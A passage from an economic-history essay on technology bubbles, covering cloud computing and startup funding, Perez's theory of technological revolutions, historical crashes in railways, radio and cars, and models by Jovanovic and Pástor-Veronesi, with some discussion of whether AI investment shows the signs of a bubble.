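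The paper uses a simple model to explain why this changes which startups get funded. Suppose that an investor pays $X$ to put a startup through a first test and, if it passes, another $Y$ to continue. After passing, the startup has a chance $p$ of being worth $V$, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The first investment is worthwhile only if the chance of passing the test is at least

$$\frac{X}{pV - Y}.$$

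In the paper's example, $V$ is $100 million, $p$ is 40% and $Y$ is $10 million, so a startup that has passed is worth $30 million before the second payment. The startup needs at least a 13% chance of passing if the test costs $4 million, but only 7% if it costs $2 million. The lower cost therefore makes a startup with a 10% chance a good investment, when it would have been a bad one before.

As in hot markets, the extra failures could mean that investors were backing riskier startups or simply worse ones. The startups that passed rose more in value, which again points to risk, but here the cause is the lower cost of trying rather than an abundance of money. Founders in the affected industries also became younger and were less likely to have started a company before. Venture firms made more small investments and supervised each one less, and they were less likely to take a seat on the board.

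Open-source software is the most serious rival explanation for the fall in first investments, because it became popular in the same decade and helped the same kinds of companies. Ewens and colleagues reply that Google searches for it were roughly constant from 2004, with no jump in 2006, and that the fall began only with AWS. Searches are weak evidence of what programmers were using, and the researchers accept that free software may also have lowered costs. Y Combinator, the first of the *accelerators* that give groups of new startups a little money and advice, opened in 2005, before Amazon began renting out computers, so starting a company was probably already getting cheaper. The iPhone is easier to dismiss as an explanation, since its app store dates from 2008 and the results held without companies that made mobile apps.

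Amazon's engineers first built these services for its own shop, drawing on more than a decade of work, so this fall in costs came from investment by a company that had survived the crash. The boom contributed only indirectly, through the bonds that helped Amazon survive 2001. If Amazon had gone bankrupt, its creditors would have received warehouses and some ageing servers, and another company would probably have built a cloud business later.

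Cloud computing also came too late to explain most of the dominant firms. Of the twelve, only Airbnb, Uber and PDD started after 2006, and they account for about 3% of the group's value.

### How long the assets last

The longest-lasting part of the boom's networks may have been the empty pipes. Carriers often buried four pipes at once, pulled fibre through one and left three for later. Odlyzko says in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that at least some carriers later ran newer fibre through the spare pipes. Digging is disruptive and a city may forbid it, so an empty pipe under a busy street keeps its value even if the fibre beside it loses value.

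The engineers disagree about whether the old fibre is still usable. One thinks most of it was a standard type that should still work with modern equipment. Another knows of a large city that is replacing its older fibre with better glass, and expects construction work to cut the abandoned strands and make them worthless. A third points out that fibre unsuited to the fastest long-distance links may be fine within a city. In any case, fibre that nobody maintains or keeps records of is hard to sell.

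A share of an undersea cable's capacity stops being useful much sooner than the cable itself. Cable owners sold capacity on 25-year contracts, but a customer whose traffic doubled every year would need about eight times as much capacity after three years. Odlyzko concluded that such a contract was useful for only about three years, and that buyers should write off its cost over that period. Even a buyer who correctly predicted the internet's growth could own nearly worthless capacity long before the contract ended.

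Fibre is still scarce enough that companies pay for it. IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks* lists a July 2026 deal in which Google agreed to pay Verizon more than $1 billion for dark fibre. It also lists plans for new long-distance routes between Amazon's data centres.

Data centre buildings and their connections to the power grid can last for decades, though a new owner may have to rebuild the cooling and wiring if newer machines use more electricity. Servers have the shortest life of these assets. Cloud companies usually write them off over about five or six years, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A startup in 2002 could use servers sold off by failed dot-coms the year before, but by 2006 those servers were of little use. AI chips bought just before a bust would age in much the same way.

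## Comparisons with railways, cars, radio and other technologies

Investors lost money on networks that other people went on to use long before the first fibre-optic cables. British railway shareholders lost money in the 1840s, but many of the same lines carried trains for more than a century. The economist Carlota Perez sees such episodes as part of a regular sequence by which economies have absorbed every major group of technologies since the 1770s. If Perez is right, the dot-com crash was an ordinary stage in the growth of the internet, and the later success of internet companies needs no special explanation.

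### Perez's sequence

Perez published the theory in a 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, and restated it after the 2008 banking crisis in *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (2009). The sequence begins when established industries have filled their markets and their profits shrink. Investors then turn to entrepreneurs working on technologies that have had only minor uses for years.

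Perez calls the next two or three decades *installation*. Investors fund many competing firms. Most fail, but a few succeed so well that investors soon have more money than good projects to fund. By this stage engineers know fairly well what they can build, and investors mistake that for knowing what will be profitable. They stop caring about dividends and buy shares to resell them.

Perez thinks this speculation is necessary. A railway or a telephone network is of little use until it reaches most places, so its builders must spend heavily for years before they earn much. Investors who want dividends may well refuse to fund that, but speculators who expect to sell their shares within months don't have to care when the profits arrive.

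Then share prices crash. Losses, recession and the discovery of fraud turn the public against financiers, and governments regulate them. Perez calls this interval the *turning point*. Afterwards, companies that make things regain control of investment and can plan further ahead. In the *deployment* period, which lasts another two or three decades, growth is steadier and more people share in it. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012), Perez argues that markets cannot start this "golden age" on their own, and that the length of the recession depends on how quickly governments create suitable institutions.

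The table combines the dates in those two papers.

| Start | Technologies | Bubble | Crash | Recession | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Textile machinery, canals | Canal mania | 1793 | 1793–97 | "Great British leap" |
| 1829 | Steam, railways | Railway Mania | 1847 | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | Steel, heavy engineering | Railways, ports and telegraphs abroad, with money from London | 1890–93 | 1890–95 | Belle Époque; Progressive Era |
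| 1908 | Oil, cars, mass production | Roaring Twenties | 1929 | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Post-war boom |
| 1971 | Computers, telecommunications | Internet mania, then the financial boom of the 2000s | 2000 and 2007–08 | From 2007 | Not yet |

Each start date marks a single event, such as the trial of the *Rocket* locomotive in 1829 or Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. In the first four cases the crash began 15 to 22 years after the start date, while in the fifth, 29 years passed before even the dot-com crash. The third case fits loosely because it consists of several bubbles in distant countries such as Argentina and Australia. Perez warns readers not to apply the sequence mechanically.

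Perez's theory is mostly about whole economies. She writes that "new corporate giants" are in place by the time of the crash, but does not say whether they are the companies speculators had favoured. Two of her cases have good enough records to check this.

### British railways in the 1840s

According to Goldfarb and Kirsch's 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes*, the Railway Mania was, relative to the British economy, several times the size of the dot-com bubble. Railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850.

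Every new railway line in Britain needed an Act of Parliament. In 1846 alone Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles, when only about 2,500 were open. Spending peaked well after share prices did. In 1847, according to Perez, railway spending was an estimated 7% of national income and nearly 55% of the country's fixed investment. This delay was partly because buyers had paid only a deposit on their shares and owed the rest in instalments during construction. They therefore had to pay much of the money while prices were falling, whereas dot-com investors could stop investing. Promoters abandoned about a third of the authorised mileage, but Britain still had about 6,000 miles of railway in 1850 and 9,000 in 1860.

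Five of the leading English railway companies of the later nineteenth century had these origins:

| Company | Origin |
|---|---|
| London and North Western | Merger in 1846 of companies whose main lines had opened by 1842 |
| Great Western | Authorised in 1835; reached Bristol in 1841 |
| Midland | Merger in 1844 of lines that had opened in 1839–40 |
| North Eastern | Merger in 1854 of several companies, some with lines from around 1840 |
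| Great Northern | Authorised in June 1846; opened its line from London in 1850 |

None of the five began as a new company after the crash. Four grew out of railways that were already running when share prices peaked, and the fifth, the Great Northern, got its Act of Parliament about ten months after the peak, during the mania.

Being early was an unusually strong advantage in railways. A company that already owned the direct route between two cities was very hard to displace, because a rival needed its own Act of Parliament, land and years of construction. AltaVista had no comparable protection against Google. The railway case therefore supports the idea that useful networks remain in use after their investors lose money, but it is weak evidence on whether a crash makes it easier for new firms to succeed.

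### Radio and cars around 1929

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was the leading American radio manufacturer, patent holder and broadcaster of the 1920s. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that its shares rose from $43 in January 1926 to a peak of $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932, a drop of 97%. Even someone who had bought in January 1926 had lost about 65% by then. Counting dividends, the shares did not regain their 1929 price until the 1960s, when RCA was earning most of its money from television.

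Radio kept spreading after the crash. About 40% of American households had a set in 1930 and more than 80% in 1940, despite the Great Depression. RCA also kept its place in the industry. Its network, NBC, dated from 1926, and NBC's main rival, CBS, from 1927. The third big network, ABC, was formed in 1943 from one of RCA's two networks, which regulators had made it give up. The companies that later dominated American television therefore all grew out of businesses older than the crash. Philco overtook RCA in radio sets in about 1930, but it was an established battery maker that had moved into radio before the crash.

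The big American carmakers were older still. Ford began in 1903, General Motors in 1908 and Chrysler in 1925. Radio ownership kept growing, but car production fell from 5.3 million vehicles in 1929 to about 1.3 million in 1932 and did not pass its old record until 1949. Cars cost far more than radios, and a family short of money could keep its old car. A crash can therefore set a technology back by many years if a deep depression comes with it. The recession of 2001 was mild, which is probably one reason internet use barely slowed.

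In all three industries, nearly all the later leaders were in business before the crash, as were seven of the twelve internet firms that later became dominant. But RCA and the trunk railways, the obvious leaders at the peak, stayed near the top as businesses, while Amazon was the only one of the twelve internet leaders of 2000 to do so.

### The golden age that has not come

The theory is hardest to apply to the dot-com crash, the case it is now most famous for. The 2002 book treated that crash as the turning point, according to a 2021 article in Stratechery, Ben Thompson's technology business newsletter. If so, a golden age should have followed within a few years.

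By 2005 Perez doubted that the Nasdaq's collapse would force the necessary changes. She told strategy+business (*Carlota Perez*) that it "was not big enough" and warned, three years before the 2008 crash, that a bursting housing bubble could bring down the world economy. After 2008 she treated the two crashes as one event, equivalent to the 1929 crash but in two stages.

Her 2009 paper gives several reasons why the first crash was not enough. Most of the losses fell on a single stock exchange. The recession was short, and interest rates fell sharply after the attacks of September 2001. China and the former Soviet bloc supplied cheap goods and new customers. The scandals at Enron and WorldCom led to stricter rules for company managers but not for banks. Each reason is plausible, but she offered them only after the golden age had failed to arrive.

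The second crash did not bring a golden age either. In 2012 Perez placed the world at the turning point, and in March 2019 she wrote on Twitter that the present was like the 1930s and that "we have not yet had a golden age". A 2022 article, which she summarises in *Articles and Blogs*, lists six reasons for the delay, mainly China and a financial system detached from the rest of the economy.

Earlier turning points lasted between two and fifteen years, according to the 2005 interview in strategy+business. If the current one began in 2000, it has lasted more than 25 years, longer than the whole installation period of the railways. If the length of this stage can vary that much, it is of little help in forecasting what follows a crash.

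Thompson thinks Perez's first view was closer to right. The two decades after the dot-com crash look to him like deployment because more than four billion people came online and some of the best investment returns came from large established companies such as Apple, Google and Amazon. He also saw signs that the era was ending, though he was not sure.

The two disagree partly about what a golden age is. Perez means broad prosperity, which she measures partly by how income is distributed. In the United States, the richest tenth received nearly half of all income before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, but only about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. By that standard, the golden age is missing. But Google, Amazon and Facebook grew enormous without it and without the reforms that Perez considers necessary, so the political part of her sequence did not produce the dominant internet firms.

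### AI as a late stage of the same revolution

Perez places AI in the technological revolution that began in 1971, as a possible third leap after microcomputers and the internet, rather than at the start of a sixth revolution. *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024) distinguishes a revolutionary technology, which can transform many industries, from a technological revolution, which is a cluster of connected innovations, usually with a cheap new input and a new infrastructure. Perez assigns AI to the existing revolution because it depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that she gave him the same answer some years ago.

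Her closest comparison is with plastics. In the 1930s nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber began to enter almost every industry. They destroyed many people's livelihoods and changed how factories worked, but they did so within the age of oil and mass production. In her account, electricity played a similar part in the age of steel.

Dependence on older technology is a weak test of whether AI is a new revolution, because every revolution in the table relied on the one before. The steel age ran largely on steam engines. In Perez's own counterexamples, cheap steel appeared late in the railway age and then became the centre of the next revolution, and the computers of the 1950s similarly came before the microprocessor. AI might resemble steel more than plastics. Perez accepts that it could prepare the ground for a sixth revolution, perhaps in combination with biotechnology and new materials.

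The choice affects forecasts based on the theory. If AI began a new revolution, a great crash should come some 15 to 30 years after its start, whenever that was. If AI belongs to the old one, a third great crash would be another departure from the original pattern, in which each revolution had a single crash followed by calmer growth. Carlota Perez does expect trouble, and her website features an August 2025 article headed "Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI". That fits her view that the turning point never ended, but this view would fit a crash at almost any date.

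### Fifty-eight technologies, with and without bubbles

Perez's list includes only revolutions that succeeded. This survivorship bias means the list cannot show whether important technologies need a bubble or how often they have one. Goldfarb and Kirsch tried to correct this bias.

They took their cases from lists of major innovations that earlier researchers had drawn up to study long waves of economic growth. They chose 58 technologies that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not anyone had speculated in them. For each, they read newspapers and histories of the time, worked out how people expected to make money, and looked for a steep rise and fall in share prices. They later applied the same framework to 30 newer technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery.

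Four factors made a bubble more likely. One is the presence of *pure plays*, companies whose fortunes depend almost wholly on one technology.

| Factor | Raises the chance of a bubble | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the profits in radio would come from sets, stations or equipment | Bell's patents settled who would profit from the telephone |
| Pure plays | Investors can buy shares in a company such as Tesla | The technology belongs to private companies or to diversified ones such as General Motors |
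| Narratives | Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic, after which 127 aviation companies sold shares | Polyester, which had no such event and no exciting story |
| Novice investors | By 2000, newcomers to venture capital made 40% of its investments, up from 10% in 1990–94 | The Great Depression, which drove small investors away |

Electric lighting comes close to an experiment, because the same system went on sale in two places with different stock markets. Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps in 1879. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and mostly kept their shares. Hardly anyone else could buy any, and no bubble followed. In London, small investors could easily buy shares in the companies that held the British rights to Brush's system, and had up to two weeks to pay. New British electrical companies registered £9 million of capital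 in the first five months of 1882, and share prices fell sharply in mid-May.

The aftermath doesn't fit Perez's theory well. Encouraged by the gas companies, Parliament passed a law that held back electric lighting, and London still lacked it well into the 1890s, when New York and Paris had it. The crash led to regulation, as Perez's theory predicts, but the regulation delayed deployment. Lighting is a single technology, not a whole technological revolution, so the case doesn't refute Perez, but it shows that politicians can do harm when they respond to a crash.

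Many important technologies had no bubble. Insulin saved the lives of diabetic children without causing speculation. Goldfarb and Kirsch also found no bubbles in lasers, polyester, freon or FM radio. Large companies with profits from other products developed several of these. DuPont, for example, could pay for a polyester factory without persuading the public to invest in polyester. Speculators seem to matter most when new companies have to build something expensive before anyone will pay for it, which is close to Perez's argument about infrastructure.

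*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu and three colleagues, looked for bubbles in the share prices of the companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It found them for about 73% of the innovations, according to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018). The study required share prices, so it could not include technologies sold only by private companies, which cannot have stock market bubbles.

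### Eight out of eight

Goldfarb and Kirsch rate technologies from 0 to 8 by how strongly the four factors were present. In autumn 2025 Goldfarb told the journalist Brian Merchant that AI scores 8. Its closest matches in the historical sample were aviation and broadcast radio, both at the centre of the boom that ended in 1929.

The scores depend on judgement, and anyone judging how exciting radio's story was in 1925 already knows what happened to RCA. The researchers sensibly fixed the framework before applying it to the thirty newer technologies, but they knew how most of those had turned out as well. The AI score is more interesting because Goldfarb gave it before the outcome was known.

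Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition of a bubble is also partly circular. They call a rise and fall in prices a bubble only if many novices were buying and a recognisable story was circulating, so the definition already includes two of the four causes they use to explain bubbles. The problem is smaller if the score is used only to predict steep rises and falls, whatever their cause. Other researchers have not settled on a better definition. *Bubbles in History*, a review of three decades of work, finds no coherent approach and criticises how much of the debate is about whether investors were rational.

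Even the price record is open to interpretation. Goldfarb and Kirsch had to build a price series for the telephone from old Boston newspapers. Shares in the Bell company rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883 and were back at $150 by the summer of 1884, which is a crash by the definition used here. But the company was in a long fight over its patents, and the price recovered to between $200 and $230 after the Supreme Court upheld them. An investor who sold in 1884 may have been reacting sensibly to the real risk that Bell would lose its patents.

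AI may not deserve full marks on one factor, because much of the money spent on it comes from companies with large profits from other businesses. In the table's terms, these companies resemble General Motors more than Tesla. In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots* (2025), DeLong says that these near-monopolists invest on a staggering scale because they fear that a rival with better AI will take those profits away, and he counts this among the features that set AI apart from earlier booms. Taking off a point would still leave AI with a high score.

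A high score means only that a bubble is more likely. Goldfarb and Kirsch don't claim that the four factors guarantee a bubble or that a bubble requires all four, and they discuss technologies that should have had bubbles but did not. The score also doesn't predict timing or whether the technology will succeed. Many investors in aviation and radio were ruined, but both became huge industries.

### Shakeouts without a crash

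Many of the first firms in a new industry disappear even if share prices stay stable. In 1982 the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper published a study of how the number of American producers changed over the life of 46 new products. In this study and a later one, a great many firms entered and then a shakeout removed a large share of them, a pattern that Janeway and colleagues describe as extremely consistent. The products ranged from cars and television to penicillin and the insecticide DDT, and all reached the market before venture capital became an organised industry.

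Economists have several explanations for why firms leave a new industry, none of which depends on a stock market. The best known is that at first nobody knows what customers want, so firms try many versions of the product. Eventually most buyers settle on one version, the *dominant design*, and the firms that make something else leave.

Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald, who studied the tyre industry, offer a different explanation. In their model, a later invention makes large-scale production much cheaper. Firms that learn to use the invention expand, prices fall, and the other firms have to close.

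In a model Klepper published in 1996, a firm's advantage comes from its size. A change that saves one dollar per car is worth $100,000 a year to a firm that makes 100,000 cars, but only $1,000 to one that makes a thousand. The larger firm can therefore afford more research into cutting costs. As prices fall, small firms can no longer cover their costs, and newcomers stop arriving because they would have to start small. The survivors tend to be early entrants, which have had the longest time to grow. The model describes Amazon's position in online retailing quite well, but not Google's in search, where a better product beat larger rivals.

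The American car industry had its shakeout in 1910–11, almost twenty years before the crash of 1929. Many dot-coms would likewise have closed in the early 2000s even if the Nasdaq had never fallen, so not every closure should be attributed to the crash. But the crash probably determined when many of them closed. In models of industry shakeouts, each market goes through its shakeout at its own pace, whereas online grocers, toy shops and portals all ran out of money at about the same time.

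The number of firms is also a poor guide to the health of a technology. Production usually keeps growing through a shakeout because the remaining firms are larger and charge less. American factories built about 180,000 cars in 1910 and 1.5 million in 1916, while many carmakers were leaving the industry.

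## Economic models of why prices fall before new firms rise

Shakeouts explain why firms leave a young industry, but not why share prices fall across a whole stock market when a useful technology arrives. Two groups of economists have modelled how this can happen even when investors make no systematic mistakes. Jeremy Greenwood, Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic argue that a technology makes established companies obsolete before the companies that will use it have listed on the stock market. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that a technology's risks become harder for investors to avoid as it spreads, so shares in the companies using it can fall just as it succeeds.

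### Obsolete incumbents and unlisted challengers

A stock market index covers only listed companies, and new technologies often start outside them. Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, point out that an inventor adds nothing to the market's value until the inventor's company holds an IPO or a listed company buys it. An *incumbent*, a firm already established when the technology arrives, can lose value as soon as investors anticipate the technology's effects.

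Suppose a country's listed companies are worth 100 in total. News of a technology cuts this to 60, because investors expect these companies to lose customers over the next ten years. If the private startups that will win those customers are worth 50, the country is richer by 10, even though the stock market's value has fallen by 40%. Once the startups list, the market's value rises to 110. Investors were right throughout, and the fall was misleading only because the market's value left out the startups.

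Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, turned this idea into a model in which new capital destroys old capital slowly, but the price of old capital falls at once. An earlier version, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), assumes that investors anticipated information technology by early 1973, that incumbents resisted it, and that takeovers failed to make many of them efficient until the mid-1980s. The model needs the assumption about takeovers because otherwise a buyer could have acquired a backward company, modernised it and preserved its value. Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, blames the resistance on ignorance, outdated training and employees with a stake in the old methods.

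### The crash of 1973–74

The model's main case is the American stock market of the early 1970s. By Jovanovic's figures, the value of listed companies fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for ten years. The ratio was still above 100% in 1972, so nearly all of the fall came in the following two years. By 1996 the ratio had recovered to 132%.

In this account, the bad news for incumbents was the microprocessor. Intel had developed its second one by late 1972, and within two years a capable programmer could buy a personal computer, with no screen or keyboard, and do calculations that had previously required a mainframe.

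New companies then accounted for most of the recovery. Companies that had been on the major exchanges in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise in market value between 1981 and 1996. The firms of 1972 lost about half their value relative to GDP and never fully recovered, according to *Evaluating the Stock Market* (Trehan 2000), a summary of a conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Microsoft, one of the companies that replaced them, did not go public until 1986.

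The pattern across industries also fits this explanation. Shares in sectors that used a lot of IT fell hardest, and service companies did worse than many manufacturers. Shares in small companies then beat the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982. Jovanovic thinks this happened because large companies were resisting the new technology.

The obvious rival explanation is the oil crisis that began in October 1973. Jovanovic rejects it because oil was too small a part of most companies' costs and shares in sectors that used a lot of oil fell no further than others. An oil shock should also reduce present earnings more than distant ones, so share prices should have fallen less than output, but they fell more.

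The model requires investors to have had a good deal of foresight. In 1973 they had to expect that incumbents would adapt badly to machines that few people had yet seen, though they did not have to know which computer companies would win. Greenwood and Jovanovic originally dated investors' loss of faith in old technologies to the late 1960s, before Intel's first microprocessor. If the date of the news can move by several years, the match between the news and the crash is less convincing.

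Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau found a similar sequence in an earlier period, though two episodes are still very little evidence for a general pattern. According to Trehan, market value also fell relative to GDP after electric power arrived, and recovered in the early 1920s as unusually many new firms listed. The recovery took longer than after 1974, perhaps because young firms found it harder to list in the earlier period.

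### Peralta-Alva's objection

If a much better technology had arrived, companies should have been investing heavily in it. Peralta-Alva (2005), in *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q*, tested the theory with a model in which firms choose how much to invest and households choose how much to save. *Tobin's q*, the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their physical assets, halved in 1973–74 and did not recover until the 1990s.

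In Peralta-Alva's model, news that a better technology will arrive later does not by itself lower q. As long as companies keep buying the old kind of machine at full price, the ones they already own must be worth full price too. The value of old machines can fall below their replacement cost only if companies stop buying them. If American companies had stopped, their capital would have shrunk by about 5% a year between 1974 and 1984, or 40% in total, but it grew by 27%.

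Peralta-Alva also tried a version in which the new technology arrives immediately, in 1974. If the new technology is 50% more productive than the old one, q falls as much as it actually did, but the share of output that companies invest jumps by 57% and output grows faster than its trend until 1990. In reality, growth was slow in the mid-1970s, and average productivity growth in 1973–89 was a third of its earlier rate.

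Adding a productivity slowdown in older industries solves this problem. The model then roughly matches actual output and investment, but it produces a fall in q of only 20%, well under half of the actual fall. Share prices in the model also start to recover immediately instead of staying low for a decade. Peralta-Alva's result is consistent with IT being one cause of the crash, but makes it hard to believe that IT was the only one.

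Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, also attribute the crash to obsolescence, but they trace it to energy-saving technology. Expensive energy led companies to develop machines that used less of it, and their old machines lost value. Peralta-Alva reports that this explains more than half of the fall in share prices, as well as the slow growth. Jovanovic's point that oil was a small part of costs does not apply here, because the damage comes from replacing machines rather than from paying for fuel. The theory does not explain why shares in heavy users of oil fell no further than those of other companies.

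### The internet companies of 2000

This model does not fit the dot-com crash well, because the new companies' shares fell the most in 2000. It does help explain why the Nasdaq was a poor measure of the internet's prospects. Five of the twelve dominant firms were in business before the peak but listed after it, so the index in 2000 did not include their value.

In June 2000, three months after technology stocks peaked, Jovanovic used the 1920s to predict the fate of the internet companies. Firms that listed in the 1920s, when electricity and cars were spreading, went through the crash of 1929 and the Depression. But by 1998 they were worth nearly $1.5 trillion, far more than firms that listed in any other decade before the 1960s. Jovanovic expected the surviving internet companies to make up for the losers "to an extraordinary extent".

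Amazon's value of $2.9 trillion supports that forecast. But a group of companies can become more valuable without giving a good return to the people who bought their shares at the peak, because companies raise and reinvest more money as they grow. Those shareholders may wait decades to recover their money, as RCA's did.

### A technology on trial

A model of the Nasdaq's fall has to explain why the new companies' own shares fell. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) divides the economy into a large "old economy" and a tiny "new economy" that tries out a new technology. At first nobody knows whether the technology raises or lowers productivity, and the old economy cannot go back once it adopts it, so adopting it everywhere at once would be reckless. A small-scale trial costs nothing in the model, and investors learn about the technology by watching the new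 companies.

The old economy adopts the technology only if the expected gain in yearly productivity is at least

$$\frac{-\ln(1-\kappa)}{A} + \frac{(\gamma-1)\,A\,\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the fraction of capital that the switch uses up, $A$ is roughly the number of years for which the gain would last, $\gamma$ measures how much people dislike risk, and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty that remains about the gain. In the paper's main example, $\kappa$ is 10%, $A$ is about 18, $\gamma$ is 4 and $\sigma$ is about 3.5 percentage points. The capital used up adds only about 0.6 percentage points to the required gain, while risk adds about 3.3. The expected gain must therefore be nearly 4 percentage points, in an economy where capital produces about 12% a year. When a technology first appears, its chance of passing this test eight years later is only about 2%.

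During the trial, the risk is mostly *idiosyncratic*, so investors can make it negligible by owning many other investments. If the technology disappoints, a few small companies suffer. As adoption becomes likely, the whole economy starts to depend on a technology whose value is still uncertain. The risk becomes *systematic*, which means investors can no longer avoid it by diversifying, so they demand a higher return for bearing it. This return is the *discount rate*, and when it rises, the same future earnings are worth less today.

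A standard formula calculates a share's price by dividing its expected cash flow by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the price can fall while the business improves.

| Stage | Expected cash flow | Discount rate minus growth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale trial | 1.0 | 4% | 25 |
| Good results | 1.3 | 4.2% | About 31 |
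| Adoption close | 1.5 | 7% | About 21 |

Between the last two stages, expected cash flow rises by 15% but the price falls by 31%. If the gap had stayed at 4.2%, the price would have risen to about 36. Good news mainly raises expected cash flow early in the trial, but later it mainly raises the chance of adoption, and with it the discount rate.

In the model, people adopt a technology that lowers the value of their shares because they care about their future wealth, which they expect to rise, and not about today's share price. Pástor and Veronesi get the same result in a version where competing firms each try to maximise their own market value. Each firm gains from using the same technology as the others, but ignores the risk that its decision adds for everyone else.

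Their earlier work on uncertain growth helps to explain why the new companies' shares are so expensive to begin with. Fox's (2025) column *This Is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* gives an example using the same formula. A share that pays a $1 dividend is worth $20 if the discount rate is 10% and the dividend is certain to grow by 5% a year. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth $55.56, because it would be worth $100 with fast growth and $11 with slow growth. Modest bad news that lowers the chance of fast growth from 50% to 40% would cut the price by 16%, to $46.67, without any change in investors' mood.

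### Tests on the internet and American railways

Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with two episodes. For the internet, they used the Nasdaq to represent the new economy and shares on the older American exchanges to represent the old one. For railways, they compared railway shares with other shares on the New York exchange before the Civil War. A key measure is *beta*, the average percentage by which the new companies' shares move when the other shares move by 1%. In the model, beta rises sharply as adoption approaches.

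| | Internet, 1992–2005 | American railways, 1830–1861 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption date that fits the model | 2002 | About 1857 |
| Beta of the new companies | From 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002 | From about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856 |
| Yearly volatility of new companies' shares | From 11% in 1995 to 47% in early 2002 | 33.5% in 1857 |
| Yearly volatility of other shares | From 8% in 1995 to 21% in late 2002 | 23.1% in 1857 |
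| Fall in new companies' shares | Back to their 1996 level by October 2002 | 58% from June 1853 to October 1857 |
| Fall in other shares | Much smaller | 34% over the same period |

American railways expanded from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to more than 30,000 in 1860, so the date of 1857 is believable. But the price data are thin, with returns available for no more than five railway shares in any month before 1848, and Pástor and Veronesi's estimates of beta have wide margins of error. Railway share prices also drifted downwards over much of the period, so the case is better evidence about the fall than about the boom. The banking panic of 1857 could also explain the fall, but Pástor and Veronesi reply that share prices had started to fall and interest rates had started to rise some months before it.

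The internet data are much better and match the model closely, but nobody observed the moment of adoption. Pástor and Veronesi chose 2002 as the date partly because beta peaked and share prices reached their low that year, which are the facts the model is meant to explain. Productivity growth is a more independent check. It rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005, as the model predicts for the period after adoption.

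Pástor and Veronesi also cite a study by Sreedhar Bharath and Siva Viswanathan of 252 traditional companies that opened commercial websites. Companies that did so before March 2000 became riskier mostly in ways that investors could diversify away, while those that did so later had an increase in systematic risk. This is good support for the model because the evidence comes from individual companies rather than the same two indexes.

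The most direct challenge comes from *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026). It argues that, with the original paper's main parameter values, the rise and fall in prices depends on the simplifying assumption that the old economy decides on a fixed date whether to adopt the new technology. When firms can adopt at any time, a bubble is not a natural result. Gutierrez and Ready also looked in the dot-com data for a pattern that only this mechanism would produce, and found no sign of it.

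Pástor and Veronesi had also tried a flexible adoption date and reported a slightly weaker version of the same rise and fall. They averaged only the simulations in which adoption came between years eight and ten, which may explain some of the disagreement. If Gutierrez and Ready are right, risk may still have risen during the crash, but this model would not explain why prices rose so high and then collapsed.

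### Why the pattern is visible only afterwards

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of their model economy. In the roughly 2% that ended in adoption, the new companies' shares on average rose and then fell. In the rest, prices drifted down slightly without a boom. Across all 50,000 histories, investors earned the returns they had expected, so nobody could have made money by betting on a crash.

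Historians see stock prices rise and fall because they study technologies that succeeded. This is an unusual form of survivorship bias, because it makes the shareholders look foolish. An investor at the peak does not know whether the technology will be widely adopted. Prices fall as adoption becomes more likely, and the fall has already happened by the time investors are sure of adoption. If adoption becomes less likely instead, the discount rate stops rising.

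The model therefore implies that a crash should accompany a technology's success, but some crashes don't fit. Shares in London's electric lighting companies collapsed in 1882, but the city was still poorly lit more than a decade later. Pástor and Veronesi themselves mention the biotechnology boom of the 1980s, after which most of the shares lost three quarters of their value. The economy as a whole did not then come to depend on biotechnology.

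A model by the economist Joseph Zeira, which Trehan also summarises, avoids this difficulty. Investors see profits growing but do not know how long the growth will last. The longer they expect it to last, the higher they bid prices, and when it stops, some of them are disappointed and prices crash. After the crash, prices should often still be above their pre-boom level, because the growth in profits was real. The Nasdaq's low in October 2002 was slightly above its level when Netscape listed.

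### Evidence of mispricing

Other economists think that many internet shares were simply mispriced, and the evidence for some of those shares is very strong. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler (2003) studied 18 technology *carve-outs*, in which a parent company sells part of a subsidiary to the public. In all 18, the parent also planned to give away the rest. In six of them, including 3Com's sale of Palm, the parent was at some point worth less than its stake in the subsidiary.

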